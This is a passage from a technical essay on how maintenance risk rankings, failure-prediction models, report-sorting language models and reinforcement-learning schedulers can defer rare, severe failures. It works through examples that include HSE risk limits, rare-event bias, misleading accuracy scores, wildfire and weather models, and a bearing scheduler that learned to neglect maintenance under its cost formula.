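*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. Quantities avoid ties and distorted distances, but they can still contain arbitrary judgements. In the blood study, the researchers assigned severities in powers of ten, with 100,000 for HIV and 10 for TT virus, which they graded as needing little or no treatment. HIV had a frequency of 1 in a million and TT virus 3 in 10. Multiplying severity by frequency gives a risk of 0.1 for HIV and 3 for TT virus, so the milder infection scores 30 times higher. A reader who finds that order absurd probably disagrees with the severity figures. A maintenance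 score has the same weakness if it assigns convenient round numbers to a death and a broken pump.

### Risk removed per pound

Money and crew time are limited, so planners often divide the risk a job removes by its cost. If each job removes the whole risk for a year, the seal scores £6,000 ÷ £2,000 = 3 and the vessel scores £200,000 ÷ £400,000 = 0.5. The seal ranks higher even though both probabilities are correct.

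This ranking can be right. For the price of the vessel repair, a company with 200 similar seals could renew them all and remove £1.2 million of expected loss instead of £200,000. When each job costs little compared with the budget, doing jobs in order of these ratios removes close to the most expected loss possible for the money. If a vessel failure would hurt nobody and the company could survive a £200 million loss, it is sound to defer the repair while there are enough better jobs to do.

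The ratio depends heavily on how the planner sets it up, however:

- **How long the benefit lasts.** If the seal needs renewing every year but the vessel repair lasts ten years at the same yearly risk, the repair removes £2 million of expected loss and its ratio rises to 5. The order changes once the repair lasts more than six years, or somewhat longer if the planner discounts future losses.
- **What is scarce.** Suppose the seal takes 8 crew-hours and the vessel 200, because most of the £400,000 goes on steel and contractors. Per crew-hour, the seal removes £750 of yearly risk and the vessel £1,000, so the vessel comes first if crews are the bottleneck.
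- **What counts as the job.** Running the vessel at lower pressure might cost £20,000 in lost output and halve the chance of failure. That step scores £100,000 ÷ £20,000 = 5 and beats the seal, but it never appears on a list that contains only the full repair.

Cox (2009) shows in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that working down a list can also fail to pick the best set of jobs when their uncertain benefits are correlated. For example, repairs to ten vessels may all depend on the same diagnosis of why the steel is corroding. If the diagnosis is wrong, all ten repairs fail. An operator who wants to avoid very bad outcomes might do five of them and spend the rest of the budget on something unrelated, but scoring each job separately doesn't account for the benefit of spreading the risk.

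### Where limits on risk override the ratio

Now suppose the vessel stands beside a housing estate and its failure would kill 50 people. The £200 million may already include those deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued an avoided death at about £1.65 million in 2008, which puts 50 deaths at £82.5 million. If so, the ratio is still 0.5. Putting a monetary value on each death allows deaths to be traded against seal leaks.

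British safety policy restricts that trade. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) points out that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. It proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site be regarded as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The vessel's frequency is five times that limit. HSE also suggests a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk of death to any member of the public. A neighbour who would certainly die if the vessel burst faces ten times that risk. If the vessel waits in such cases because the seals give better value, a wrong objective has caused the deferral.

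Below the limits, operators must still reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is a much stricter test than whether the benefit exceeds the cost. Even if the vessel repair lasted only one year, its cost would be twice its benefit, which is well below the suggested upper limit of ten times mentioned in the withdrawn guidance. The test also applies to each measure separately, so operators cannot leave one out because another offers better value.

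HSE still uses this framework for its own decisions but does not present it as guidance for operators. The numerical limits are guidelines, and the one for 50 deaths applies to a whole site. If forty vessels each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident, their combined chance would be 1 in 2,500. That is over the limit, even though each vessel looks safe when a model scores it alone.

The limits also depend on the same estimate as the ranking, so at the model's figure of 1 in 100,000, the vessel passes both tests and nobody has to act. HSE partly allows for this by expecting operators to follow recognised good practice whatever the risk estimate. Its *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice where the potential consequences are high. If good practice calls for a wall-thickness survey every two years, the survey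 is due even when the estimated probability is tiny.

### One label for every failure

Many maintenance databases have a single field for whether the equipment failed. A model trained on that field predicts failures of any kind, so the common kinds determine the ranking.

Suppose a company has 1,000 process units, each with one pump seal and one vessel. Half are type A, with old seals and sound vessels, and half are type B, with newer seals and thinning vessels.

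| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a seal failure | 30% | 10% |
| Yearly chance of a vessel failure | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of any failure | 30.0% | 10.1% |
| Expected loss | £8,000 | £202,000 |

A model that predicts "any failure" perfectly ranks every type A unit above every type B unit, although a type B unit has about 25 times the expected loss. Multiplying the prediction by an average cost per failure doesn't change the order, because the same average applies to both types.

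Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the problem. In a typical year, the company records about 200 seal failures and has about a 50% chance of recording one vessel failure. If someone deleted every vessel failure from the training data, the score for type B would fall only from 10.1% to 10.0%. The probabilities in this example are right, so the problem is the objective.

If the company labels each failure mode separately, it can assign the right cost to each. The vessel model would then have about one failure every two years to learn from, a shortage that was not visible under the single label. Some companies may pool their labels to have enough cases to train a model.

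### Jobs that never reach the front

Computer scientists call it starvation when an old job is quietly deferred because new ones keep ranking above it. Suppose crews finish 100 jobs a month, highest scores first, and 300 jobs rank above the vessel. The vessel's wait depends on how many higher-scoring jobs arrive each month.

| New jobs a month that rank above the vessel | Crew capacity left for the older jobs | Time until the 300 jobs ahead are gone |
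|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 a month | 5 years |
| 99 | 1 a month | 25 years |
| 100 or more | None | Never |

Four extra jobs a month, or 4% of the crews' capacity, lengthen the vessel's wait from five years to 25. With five extra jobs a month, the vessel never reaches the front of the queue, although its own score hasn't changed.

A better model can therefore make starvation worse. Suppose the operator installs vibration sensors that find more seals in the early stages of failure. Each new seal job has an expected loss of £6,000, so it ranks above a vessel that the model scores at £2,000. The seal faults are real, but repairing them uses up the spare capacity that would eventually have gone to the vessel. Monthly figures would probably improve, with more faults found and fewer breakdowns.

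Meanwhile the risk accumulates. If the vessel's yearly chance of failure stays at 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 1.0%

and the expected loss over the period is about £2 million. A thinning wall is unlikely to stay at the same risk, however. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and grows by 30% each year, it reaches about 1.1% in the tenth year, and the ten-year total is about 4.2%, or £8.4 million. A score that the model calculated in the first year and never updated would miss this increase completely.

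Across a fleet, the same neglect makes an accident likely. If an operator passes over 100 such vessels for ten years, and each has a constant, independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Any single vessel has about a 99% chance of getting through the ten years without failing, and retraining the model on that record may lower the vessel's score again.

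## Experiments on models that predict failures or sort reports

In the example of the pump seal and the thinning vessel, the seal ranks ahead of the vessel only if the vessel's estimated probability is about 33 times too low. Experiments on fitted models show how errors that large can arise. The best-known statistical bias against rare events usually causes a much smaller error. A more serious problem is that a model may never predict a rare failure type even though its overall test scores look excellent.

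### Why fitted models understate rare events

Logistic regression is a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It adds a constant to a weighted sum of the inputs and converts the total, known as the log-odds, into a probability. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that the model's probabilities for rare events tend to be too low. Their data on wars had 303,814 records, one for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, and 1,042 of them (0.34%) recorded a war.

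One reason a model can underestimate the risk of rare failures is that a few failures don't show the full range of conditions in which failures happen. Suppose failing bearings usually vibrate more than sound ones. Records of thousands of sound bearings show precisely how much a sound bearing can vibrate, but records of five failed bearings probably don't include one that failed while vibrating only slightly, even if such failures happen. The model therefore sets the threshold between sound and failing bearings too high and underestimates the risk for bearings just below it.

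The other cause is that the usual calculation treats the fitted weights as exact. Suppose the best estimate of a failure probability is 1 in 1,000, but the true figure is equally likely to be three times that or a third of it. The average of 3 in 1,000 and 0.33 in 1,000 is about 1.7 in 1,000, so ignoring the uncertainty makes the estimate too low.

King and Zeng give a rough formula for the bias in the constant, for a simple case with one input whose weight is already known:

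bias in log-odds ≈ (p − 0.5) ÷ (n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of records and p is the average probability of the event. When p is small, the bias is close to −1 ÷ (2 × the number of events).

| Records | Failures | Bias in log-odds | Effect on a small probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | −0.05 | About 5% too low |
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.50 | About 39% too low |
| 100,000 | 10 | −0.05 | About 5% too low |
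| 100,000 | 1 | −0.50 | About 39% too low |

The formula is crude with so few failures, but it shows that the bias depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Having a hundred times as many records of sound equipment would not change the bias.

An estimate that is 39% too low is wrong by a factor of 1.6, far less than 33. An error in the constant lowers the log-odds of every item in the model by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Such an error matters mainly when planners compare the results with those of a model for another failure mode.

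The bias can be larger in more complex cases. Even with 20,000 simulated records, of which 0.15%, or about 30, were events, King and Zeng's corrected estimates differed from the ordinary ones by up to 1.8 percentage points. Comparing predicted and actual totals would not reveal the bias, because a logistic regression with a constant always reproduces the number of events in its training data.

This bias is fairly easy to reduce. King and Zeng provide corrections, and Allison, in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, favours penalised likelihood, which takes almost no extra computing time. But no correction can make up for missing wall-thickness readings, which made the earlier estimate for the thinning vessels about 90 times too low.

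### Scores that look good while failures go unnoticed

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. If 3% of machines fail, a model that never predicts a failure is 97% accurate. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Robust Baselines and Probability Calibration for TPM-Oriented Predictive Maintenance* (Luche, Goussain and Freitas, 2026) compares these scores with the results that matter to a maintenance team. The researchers used AI4I 2020, a public set of 10,000 synthetic milling-machine records with readings for temperature, speed, torque and tool wear. They merged all the failure types into one label, which applies to about 3.4% of the records. They tested each model on data that was not used to train it.

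| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Share of failures caught | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the observed failure rate | 93.9% | 0.50 | 2% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 82.0% | 0.90 | 83% | 14% |
| Neural network | 97.8% | 0.97 | 53% | 80% |
| Neural network, with artificial failures added in training | 95.6% | 0.96 | 83% | 43% |

The plain neural network has the best accuracy and AUC in the table, but it misses almost half of the failures. Logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90, but six out of seven of its alarms are false.

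Some of these differences come from where the researchers set the alarm threshold. A ranking has no threshold, but crews can get only so far down the list. To catch 90% of the failures, the network trained with artificial failures had to flag 1,502 of the 10,000 records, of which 306 were real failures. An operator with time for only 500 inspections would miss more failures.

AUC can also hide a failure type completely, because it is an average over all failures. Suppose a model ranks each of 95 common failures above 98% of the sound items, but ranks each of five rare failures above only 20% of them. The AUC is

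0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.94

Most engineers would be pleased with this score, although the model does worse than chance on the rare failures.

### Recall for each failure type

Alnahhal, Tabash and colleagues (2026) used the same synthetic data in *A Comparative Study of Imbalance-Handling Methods in Multiclass Predictive Maintenance* but kept the failure types separate. They trained random forest, XGBoost, support vector machine, nearest-neighbour and logistic regression models. XGBoost is a widely used method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

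The researchers combined each model with four ways of handling the shortage of failures. They left the data unchanged, copied examples of every failure type, copied only the two rarest types, or gave rare types more weight in training. One of the 20 combinations, the support vector machine with copies of every type, ran out of memory. The researchers ran each of the other 19 three times, training on 80% of the records and testing on the rest.

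The training data had 7,722 records without a failure, but only 34 tool wear failures and 15 random failures. The table gives the share of each type that four of the combinations caught, averaged over the three runs.

| Failure type | XGBoost, data left alone | Logistic regression, two rarest types copied | Logistic regression, rare types weighted | Nearest neighbours, all types copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
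| Heat dissipation | 89% | 56% | 92% | 56% |
| Power | 81% | 71% | 94% | 63% |
| Overstrain | 64% | 82% | 84% | 73% |
| Several at once | 25% | 33% | 58% | 50% |
| Tool wear (34 examples) | 0% | 50% | 46% | 17% |
| Random (15 examples) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.842 | 0.636 | 0.614 | 0.489 |

XGBoost trained on the unaltered data tied with its weighted version for the highest macro-F1 and had an accuracy of 98.5%, but it caught no tool wear failures or random failures. Alnahhal and colleagues explain that XGBoost picks the splits that best separate the data as a whole, and that separating 34 records from thousands adds little to that separation.

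The macro-F1 score should have been low enough to show that the model missed two failure types entirely. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes with equal weight. A class with no correct predictions should count as zero, so a model that misses two of the seven classes, which include "no failure", can't score above 5 ÷ 7, or 0.714. The published 0.842 is possible only if the calculation left out the missed types.

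Another published score supports this explanation. The geometric mean of the shares caught is zero if any share is zero, but the published value for the same model is 0.81. The researchers kept all seven classes in the data, so the software probably skipped values it could not define. If the two missed classes counted as zero, the macro-F1 for XGBoost would be at most about 0.60.

This weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that catching more rare failures lowers overall performance. When the researchers copied examples of every type, XGBoost began to catch a few tool wear failures and its macro-F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.762. But its accuracy rose slightly, and the average share caught across all classes rose from 51% to 57%. Macro-F1 probably fell at least partly because the average now included tool wear, which had a low score.

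The choice of score also affects which model an engineer would pick. Logistic regression with extra weight on rare types caught the most failures on average, but came fifteenth out of 19 on macro-F1. It raised more false alarms, and its accuracy was 96.2%, slightly below that of a model that never predicts a failure.

The results for the rarest failure types are uncertain. Each test set had about eight tool wear failures, and in one run logistic regression caught three of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. The 22% for random failures is two out of nine. Alnahhal and colleagues suggest that detection has a practical limit when a type has fewer than 20 examples. Random failures are a poor test of this because the creators of the data generated them independently of the machine's readings, so more examples would not make them predictable.

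The study tests rare failures but not severe ones. Tool wear failures make up about 0.4% of the training records, and a worn tool in a milling machine is not catastrophic. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would most likely not appear in 8,000 records, leaving no examples to copy or give extra weight to.

### What rebalancing does to the probabilities

Ranking by expected loss requires accurate probabilities as well as a good order, so Luche and colleagues also measured calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They rebalanced the data with SMOTE, a common technique that creates artificial failures by interpolating between real ones.

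SMOTE barely changed how well the neural network ranked failures above sound records. Average precision, a measure of ranking quality that suits rare events, was 0.719 without it and 0.723 with it. But the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies grew from 0.3 to 4.0 percentage points, which is larger than the overall failure rate of 3.4%.

Rebalancing the data does little harm if planners use the model only to order jobs for a single failure mode. It can badly distort a list that ranks jobs across several failure modes by probability times cost. If an operator rebalances the data for only some failure modes, those modes move up the list for no good reason.

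However, good calibration on this measure is very weak evidence that a model predicts rare severe failures accurately. The researchers sorted the predictions into ten equal bands, so every probability from 0% to 10% falls in the same one. If a model gave every vessel in a fleet a 1 in 100,000 probability of severe failure when the true probability was 1 in 1,000, the measured gap would be only 0.1 percentage points, but expected losses calculated from its predictions would be 100 times too low.

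Luche and colleagues recommend a random forest where probabilities directly trigger maintenance, because its calibration looked more stable when they pooled the test results. However, the plain neural network had a smaller average calibration gap, at 1.0 percentage point against 5.8 for the random forest, but it missed almost half of the failures at the standard threshold. Neither model is clearly better.

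### Power-line ignitions in California

*Predicting Electricity Infrastructure Induced Wildfire Risk in California* (Yao, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2022) models fires that started at Pacific Gas and Electric's power lines between 2015 and 2019. Each record described one line on one day, with its weather, vegetation and equipment. Only 0.06% of the roughly 2.5 million records for local distribution lines (feeders) included an ignition. The researchers trained their models on data from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on the 2019 fire season, which is a stricter test than holding out random records.

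The best feeder model had an AUC of 0.776, so it scored a day with an ignition higher than a day without one about 78% of the time. If the same held within a single day, about 470 of the 2,097 feeders would rank above the one that started a fire. The ranking is useful for choosing where to look first, but crews would still have a long list. Rebalancing helped logistic regression, the simplest model, most. Extra weight on ignitions raised its AUC from 0.668 to 0.757, while discarding some uneventful records raised that of the best tree-based model by only about 0.02.

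High-voltage transmission lines better illustrate the problem of rare, severe failures. A failed transmission line started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 84 people. Yao and colleagues found only 26 ignitions in five years on the 60–70 kV transmission lines they studied. That was too few to build a useful model, so they predicted fallen wires instead, with an AUC of 0.824.

A fallen wire is a reasonable substitute for an ignition because it often comes before one. But the measure counts a wire that falls in a winter storm the same as one that falls on dry grass, so it can mislead if wires tend to fall in different conditions from those in which fires start. In these models, wind and rain mattered most for fallen transmission wires, while feeder ignitions depended more on slow-changing vegetation and dryness.

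The researchers also dropped every record with missing data, most of which was due to poor wind-gust readings from weather stations. This removed 608 records of days with ignitions, or 24% of all such records. Routine data cleaning can easily remove a large share of the few examples of a rare outcome.

Yao and colleagues predicted only whether a fire would start and left its consequences to separate simulations of fire spread. The more recent South Australian models also treat the two separately.

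### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides much larger tests of learned models on extremes, because every forecast can soon be checked against measurements. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the European weather centre ECMWF's main high-resolution forecast, which calculates the weather from physical equations. The AI models predicted too few record-breaking events and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quoted one of the researchers as calling physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

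Two studies from October 2026 show that this comparison is too narrow to support the conclusion that learned models fail beyond their training data. The AI models in the comparison each gave a single forecast, and their developers had trained them to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of all the possible outcomes.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that tomorrow's high will be 36°C and a 10% chance that it will be 44°C, in a place where the record is 40°C. A model that has learned these odds perfectly will forecast the average, 36.8°C, and appear to have missed the chance of a record. If researchers look only at days when records were broken, even this ideal forecast will seem far too low.

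A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts, each describing one possible future. The share of forecasts above the old record gives the probability of a new one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land in 2022.

| | Physical ensemble | WeatherNext 2 (AI) | WeatherGen (AI) |
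|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.97 | About 0.95 |

The physical ensemble completely missed far more records than the AI ensembles did. It also forecast too few records, while the AI ensembles forecast about the right number. A simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's complete misses to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records.

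*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, including events well beyond the old local record. For heat two days ahead, the AI models' errors in the extreme range were 18% to 34% lower than the physical ensemble's at the old record and 55% to 62% lower at two local standard deviations beyond it. Results for wind were mixed, and the smallest AI model did worse than the physical ensemble throughout.

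The AI advantage is less clear than these figures suggest. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from days without a record, when it gave fewer false warnings. When a record did fall, its full forecast was 3% worse than the physical ensemble's, and 18% worse for the most extreme events. That most extreme group had only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave. Some rankings also reversed when the researchers checked the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather.

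Single AI forecasts may also contain more information than they appear to. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that AI models have greater potential accuracy on record-breaking events than physical models once researchers recalibrate all forecasts the same way. Physics World reports that the team behind the original comparison is now testing AI ensembles too.

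The lesson also applies to maintenance models that predict an average, such as average remaining life or repair cost. If a pump will probably last ten years but has a small chance of failing within a month, an average of nine and a half years doesn't show that risk. The lesson applies less to models that predict the probability of failure. That probability is already the average of a yes-or-no outcome, so minimizing squared error trains the model to estimate it.

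The success of the AI ensembles is weaker evidence for maintenance. Weather models train on decades of data from the whole planet, so record-breaking local weather may resemble ordinary conditions somewhere else. Maintenance datasets are much smaller. Forecasters also learn the outcome whatever they predicted, whereas maintenance data often lack outcomes for repaired and uninspected items. A record high temperature is a higher value of something that thermometers measure every day, but a cracked weld may be the first of its kind in the data. The weather studies show that learned models can predict some unprecedented events when data are plentiful, but few operators have that much data.

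### Models that read reports and work orders

Serious cases are also scarce in the data for models that sort written reports. If 20 of the 10,000 condition reports that a US nuclear plant may file in a year describe a serious safety problem, a classifier that marked all 20 as routine could still be 99.8% accurate. The important measure is the share of serious reports marked as routine, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Idaho National Laboratory's classifier still needed refinement on reports of degraded conditions, which are among the most important for a plant to sort correctly.

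Errors can also enter earlier, when software turns free text into structured records. Raj's work on rice-plant maintenance records, mentioned above, compared handwritten rules with a language model on 400 synthetic work orders. The rules identified the failure mode correctly in 88.9% of cases and the language model in 55.4%. The model often took the label "preventive" literally and treated real wear failures as planned work. When Raj let the model overrule the rules, 99 of the 357 failures disappeared from the records, so any ranking built on those records would have missed more than a quarter of the failures.

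These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Raj wrote both the rules and the program that generated the test data, so the rules fitted the data's vocabulary unusually well. The language model was gpt-oss-120b on a low reasoning setting, and much stronger models now exist. Raj's final design relies mainly on the rules and uses the language model as a second check. When their results differ, the record gets a lower confidence score and moves up the queue for human review.

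The same system ranks recurring problems by total cost, downtime or frequency, and shows how many of them account for 80% of the total. Suppose a plant's records include 40 belt failures that cost £500 each and one gearbox fire that cost £300,000. The belts come first by frequency and the fire by cost. A failure that has never happened doesn't appear in either ranking, however severe it would be.

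The system also flags any answer that rests on fewer than three events, which is a sensible warning against reading too much into a coincidence. The gearbox fire would be flagged because it happened once. A planner may move on to the belts if they take the flag to mean "unreliable", but will investigate if they take it to mean "find out more". The system also prompts technicians about an unexplained failure only after the same asset has failed in the same way at least twice. It reports a recurring problem only after three failures, by default within 60 days.

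When a report describes something outside the system's vocabulary, such as an unusual failure, the software suggests a new term and leaves the decision to an engineer. In the test, it flagged all seven failures of a kind that Raj had deliberately left out of the vocabulary. There were only seven cases and the data were synthetic, but flagging reports that the system can't classify is safer than forcing them into familiar categories.

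IBM has applied a language model to live maintenance data. In *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that summarises each asset's condition from its work orders, meter readings and known failure modes. They evaluated it on about 1,500 assets at 14 sites. The system places each asset in a category such as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and people decide what to do. A summary takes 15 to 30 seconds, while practitioners said they need 20 to 30 minutes to review one asset by hand.

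The system placed a substantial share of the assets in "Not Enough Data", which is better than filling the gaps with averages. But the system is meant to narrow down which assets people review. If they look only at "Needs Attention", the assets with the poorest records will go unexamined, and the "Not Enough Data" label will make their deferral look like a finding. Inspecting assets when they receive that label protects against this.

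The evaluation mostly measures whether the system follows its instructions. Another language model, used as a judge, rated fewer than 1% of the system's statements as unsupported by the data. When the input was work orders and basic asset details, stricter instructions raised the system's agreement with a set of fixed rules from 68% to 89%. Those rules use signs such as overdue work orders, emergency repairs, alerts and unusual meter readings. If an asset has a crack that has produced none of these signs, both the rules and the system could rate it "Normal", and the evaluation would count their agreement as a success.

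### What remains untested

None of these maintenance experiments measures how many severe failures would rank too low for crews to reach. The AI4I studies weight all failures equally, and the California study predicts ignitions but not their consequences. The data in each experiment also stay the same whatever the model predicts, so the results can't show the feedback loop in which a ranking shapes its own future training data.

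Sample size is the main obstacle to a direct test. Researchers would need about 100 severe failures in the test data to estimate the share a model catches to within ten percentage points, and few operators will ever record that many. Testing software that ranks written reports is more practical, because engineers can write realistic reports of serious defects, mix them with thousands of routine ones and count how many of the serious reports the software ranks too low.

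## Experiments on learned schedulers

Researchers can run a learned scheduler in simulation and count the failures it allows. In the most detailed recent experiment, from Hitachi, one scheduler learned to do almost no maintenance. Based on the published figures, the cost formula appears to have caused most, but not all, of this neglect.

### How a scheduler learns

At each step, the scheduler observes a state, such as the remaining life of every bearing. It then takes an action, such as servicing bearing 3 or doing nothing, and incurs a cost. Over many simulated runs, it learns a policy that keeps the total cost low. That total usually gives later costs less weight:

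total = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

Here c₀ is the cost now, c₁ the cost one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead has 37% of the weight of an immediate cost, and a cost 500 steps ahead has 0.7%. By a common rule of thumb, the policy's effective planning horizon is about 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps here.

The Hitachi study tested two standard learning methods. Deep Q-learning (DQN) trains a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probability of each action directly, raising it when the action turns out better than expected.

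### Six bearings and one crew

*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compared these methods with a conventional planner. It used vibration records from six bearings that each ran for between 515 and 2,803 steps before failing. In each 8,000-step simulation, one crew could service one bearing per step. The penalty was 1 per step for a running bearing and 25 for a service, and ranged from 100 to 10,000 for a failure. In the main version, a service returned the bearing to the start of its recorded life.

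The planner searched 20 steps ahead for the cheapest schedule with no failures, carried out the first action and then planned again. It treated any failure as infinitely costly, so the size of the penalty did not affect its choices. The learned schedulers could accept failures to reduce other costs. The table gives the average cost and number of failures per simulation, over three training runs for each learned method.

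| Failure penalty | Planner | DQN | PPO | Never maintaining (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49,176; none | 8,134; 6.0 | 15,918; 5.2 | 8,134; 6 |
| 500 | 49,176; none | 10,534; 6.0 | 32,973; 3.4 | 10,534; 6 |
| 1,000 | 49,176; none | 13,534; 6.0 | 25,330; 5.1 | 13,534; 6 |
| 5,000 | 49,176; none | 37,534; 6.0 | 47,427; 2.6 | 37,534; 6 |
| 10,000 | 49,176; none | 66,856; 5.7 | 54,780; 1.2 | 67,534; 6 |

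Under DQN, all six bearings failed at every penalty up to 5,000, and an average of 5.7 failed at the highest penalty, 10,000. PPO averaged 1.2 failures at that penalty but still cost 11% more than the planner. In a second version, where a serviced bearing got a random new lifetime, PPO's average at the same penalty rose to 3.8 failures.

### When neglect is the cheapest policy

The last column of the table follows from the paper's cost formula but does not appear in the paper. Without maintenance, the six bearings run for 7,534 steps in total and then fail, so the cost is 7,534 plus six penalties. DQN's published costs match this exactly for penalties up to 5,000.

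The planner's total cost of 49,176 can be broken down in the same way. Running six bearings for 8,000 steps costs 48,000. Each service adds 25 but saves the bearing's running cost of 1 for that step, so the remaining 1,176 corresponds to 49 services at a net cost of 24 each. Maintenance therefore accounts for only about 2% of the total.

Total neglect is cheaper than the planner's schedule until

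7,534 + 6 × penalty = 49,176

which gives a penalty of about 6,940. Below that, the objective rewards letting the whole fleet fail, because a failed bearing stops incurring running costs and the formula puts no price on lost output. At 5,000, neglect is cheaper even for the longest-lived bearing considered alone, so DQN had found the cheapest policy available.

Few operators would want that policy. If a running bearing produced output worth 1 per step, enough to cover its running cost, the break-even penalty would fall from 6,940 to about 204. Neglect would then be the more expensive choice at four of the study's five penalties. The deferral at these penalties therefore clearly results from a wrong objective.

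At 10,000, the objective favours maintenance, so the cost formula can't explain the failures. DQN's policy was worse than the planner's, costing 36% more by the measure it was supposed to minimise.

### Does discounting explain it?

Lee and colleagues tentatively blame discounting. Most failures happen well beyond the 100-step horizon, so their penalties have almost no effect on whether the scheduler pays for a service. They call this a plausible heuristic explanation, not a proof, and list other possible causes, including how the agent explores.

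Discounting is probably not the main cause, because the scheduler doesn't have to decide 500 steps ahead. It has access to each bearing's remaining life and can wait until just before the failure, when the penalty is barely discounted. At γ = 0.99, a service at that point costs 25, and running the bearing afterwards adds about 100 in discounted future costs. Servicing is therefore better whenever the penalty is above about 125.

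Raising the discount factor makes neglect more attractive in this case, because it also gives more weight to future running costs. At γ = 0.999, the break-even penalty rises to a little over 1,000. With this discount factor, DQN still let all six bearings fail at penalties up to 5,000, and an average of 5.3 fail at 10,000.

Discounting is a more serious problem when the benefit of a repair is spread over many years. If the £400,000 repair to the thinning vessel lasts ten years, it removes £2 million of expected loss, or about £548 a day. A scheduler that decides daily with γ = 0.99 counts about 100 days of that benefit, or £55,000, so it puts the repair off every day. With γ = 0.9999, it counts about £1.7 million and approves the repair.

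No discount factor (γ) is safe for every problem. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) points out that γ must exceed a critical value that depends on the problem and can't be known in advance. In a small example from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent switches to the worse of two routines when γ falls below about 0.80. Both papers favour methods based on the long-run average reward per step. These would remove the bias against distant benefits, but an average-reward scheduler using Hitachi's cost formula would still have an incentive to let bearings fail.

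### Few failures in training, and a biased choice of policy

Random exploration could also explain the result at a penalty of 10,000. Towards the end of training, DQN took a random action in 5% of steps. With seven possible actions, it would service any given bearing by chance about once every 140 steps. That is often enough to prevent most bearings from failing, even if the learned policy never chose a service.

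By this estimate, about one bearing would fail per training run, usually the shortest-lived, and the two longest-lived would almost never fail. DQN learned from small random samples of its last 50,000 steps, so only about one sample in a hundred would include a failure. In testing, the accidental services stopped and nearly all the bearings failed. This is a small-scale case of Resnikoff's problem, because the services during training would have removed the evidence that maintenance was needed. The study doesn't report failures during training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

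The researchers' method of choosing the final policy may also have favoured neglect. They saved a version every 200 training episodes, tested each one and kept the one with the lowest average cost. At penalties up to 5,000, a version that did no maintenance would have a lower average cost than one that prevented every failure. At 10,000 the method favours maintenance, so it can't explain the failures there.

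### Reward shaping and action masking

The researchers tried two simple ways to reduce failures under the learned schedulers. The first, reward shaping, multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training but left it unchanged in testing. All six bearings still failed under DQN at penalties up to 5,000. At a penalty of 10,000, DQN's average fell from 5.7 failures to 4.7, while PPO's rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.5.

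Only the result at a penalty of 10,000 is good evidence against shaping. The paper's description suggests that the final version was chosen using the original penalties. If so, at any penalty below 10,000, a version that had learned to maintain the bearings would have scored worse than one that neglected them.

A larger penalty also has no effect if the scheduler doesn't predict a failure. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example in which an unsafe action earns a reward of 1 and a safe one earns 0. The scheduler's learned cost model has no data on the unsafe outcome, so it predicts zero cost for both actions. With a penalty weight β, the unsafe action scores 1 − β × 0 = 1, however large β becomes. Real violations keep increasing β, but the policy doesn't change.

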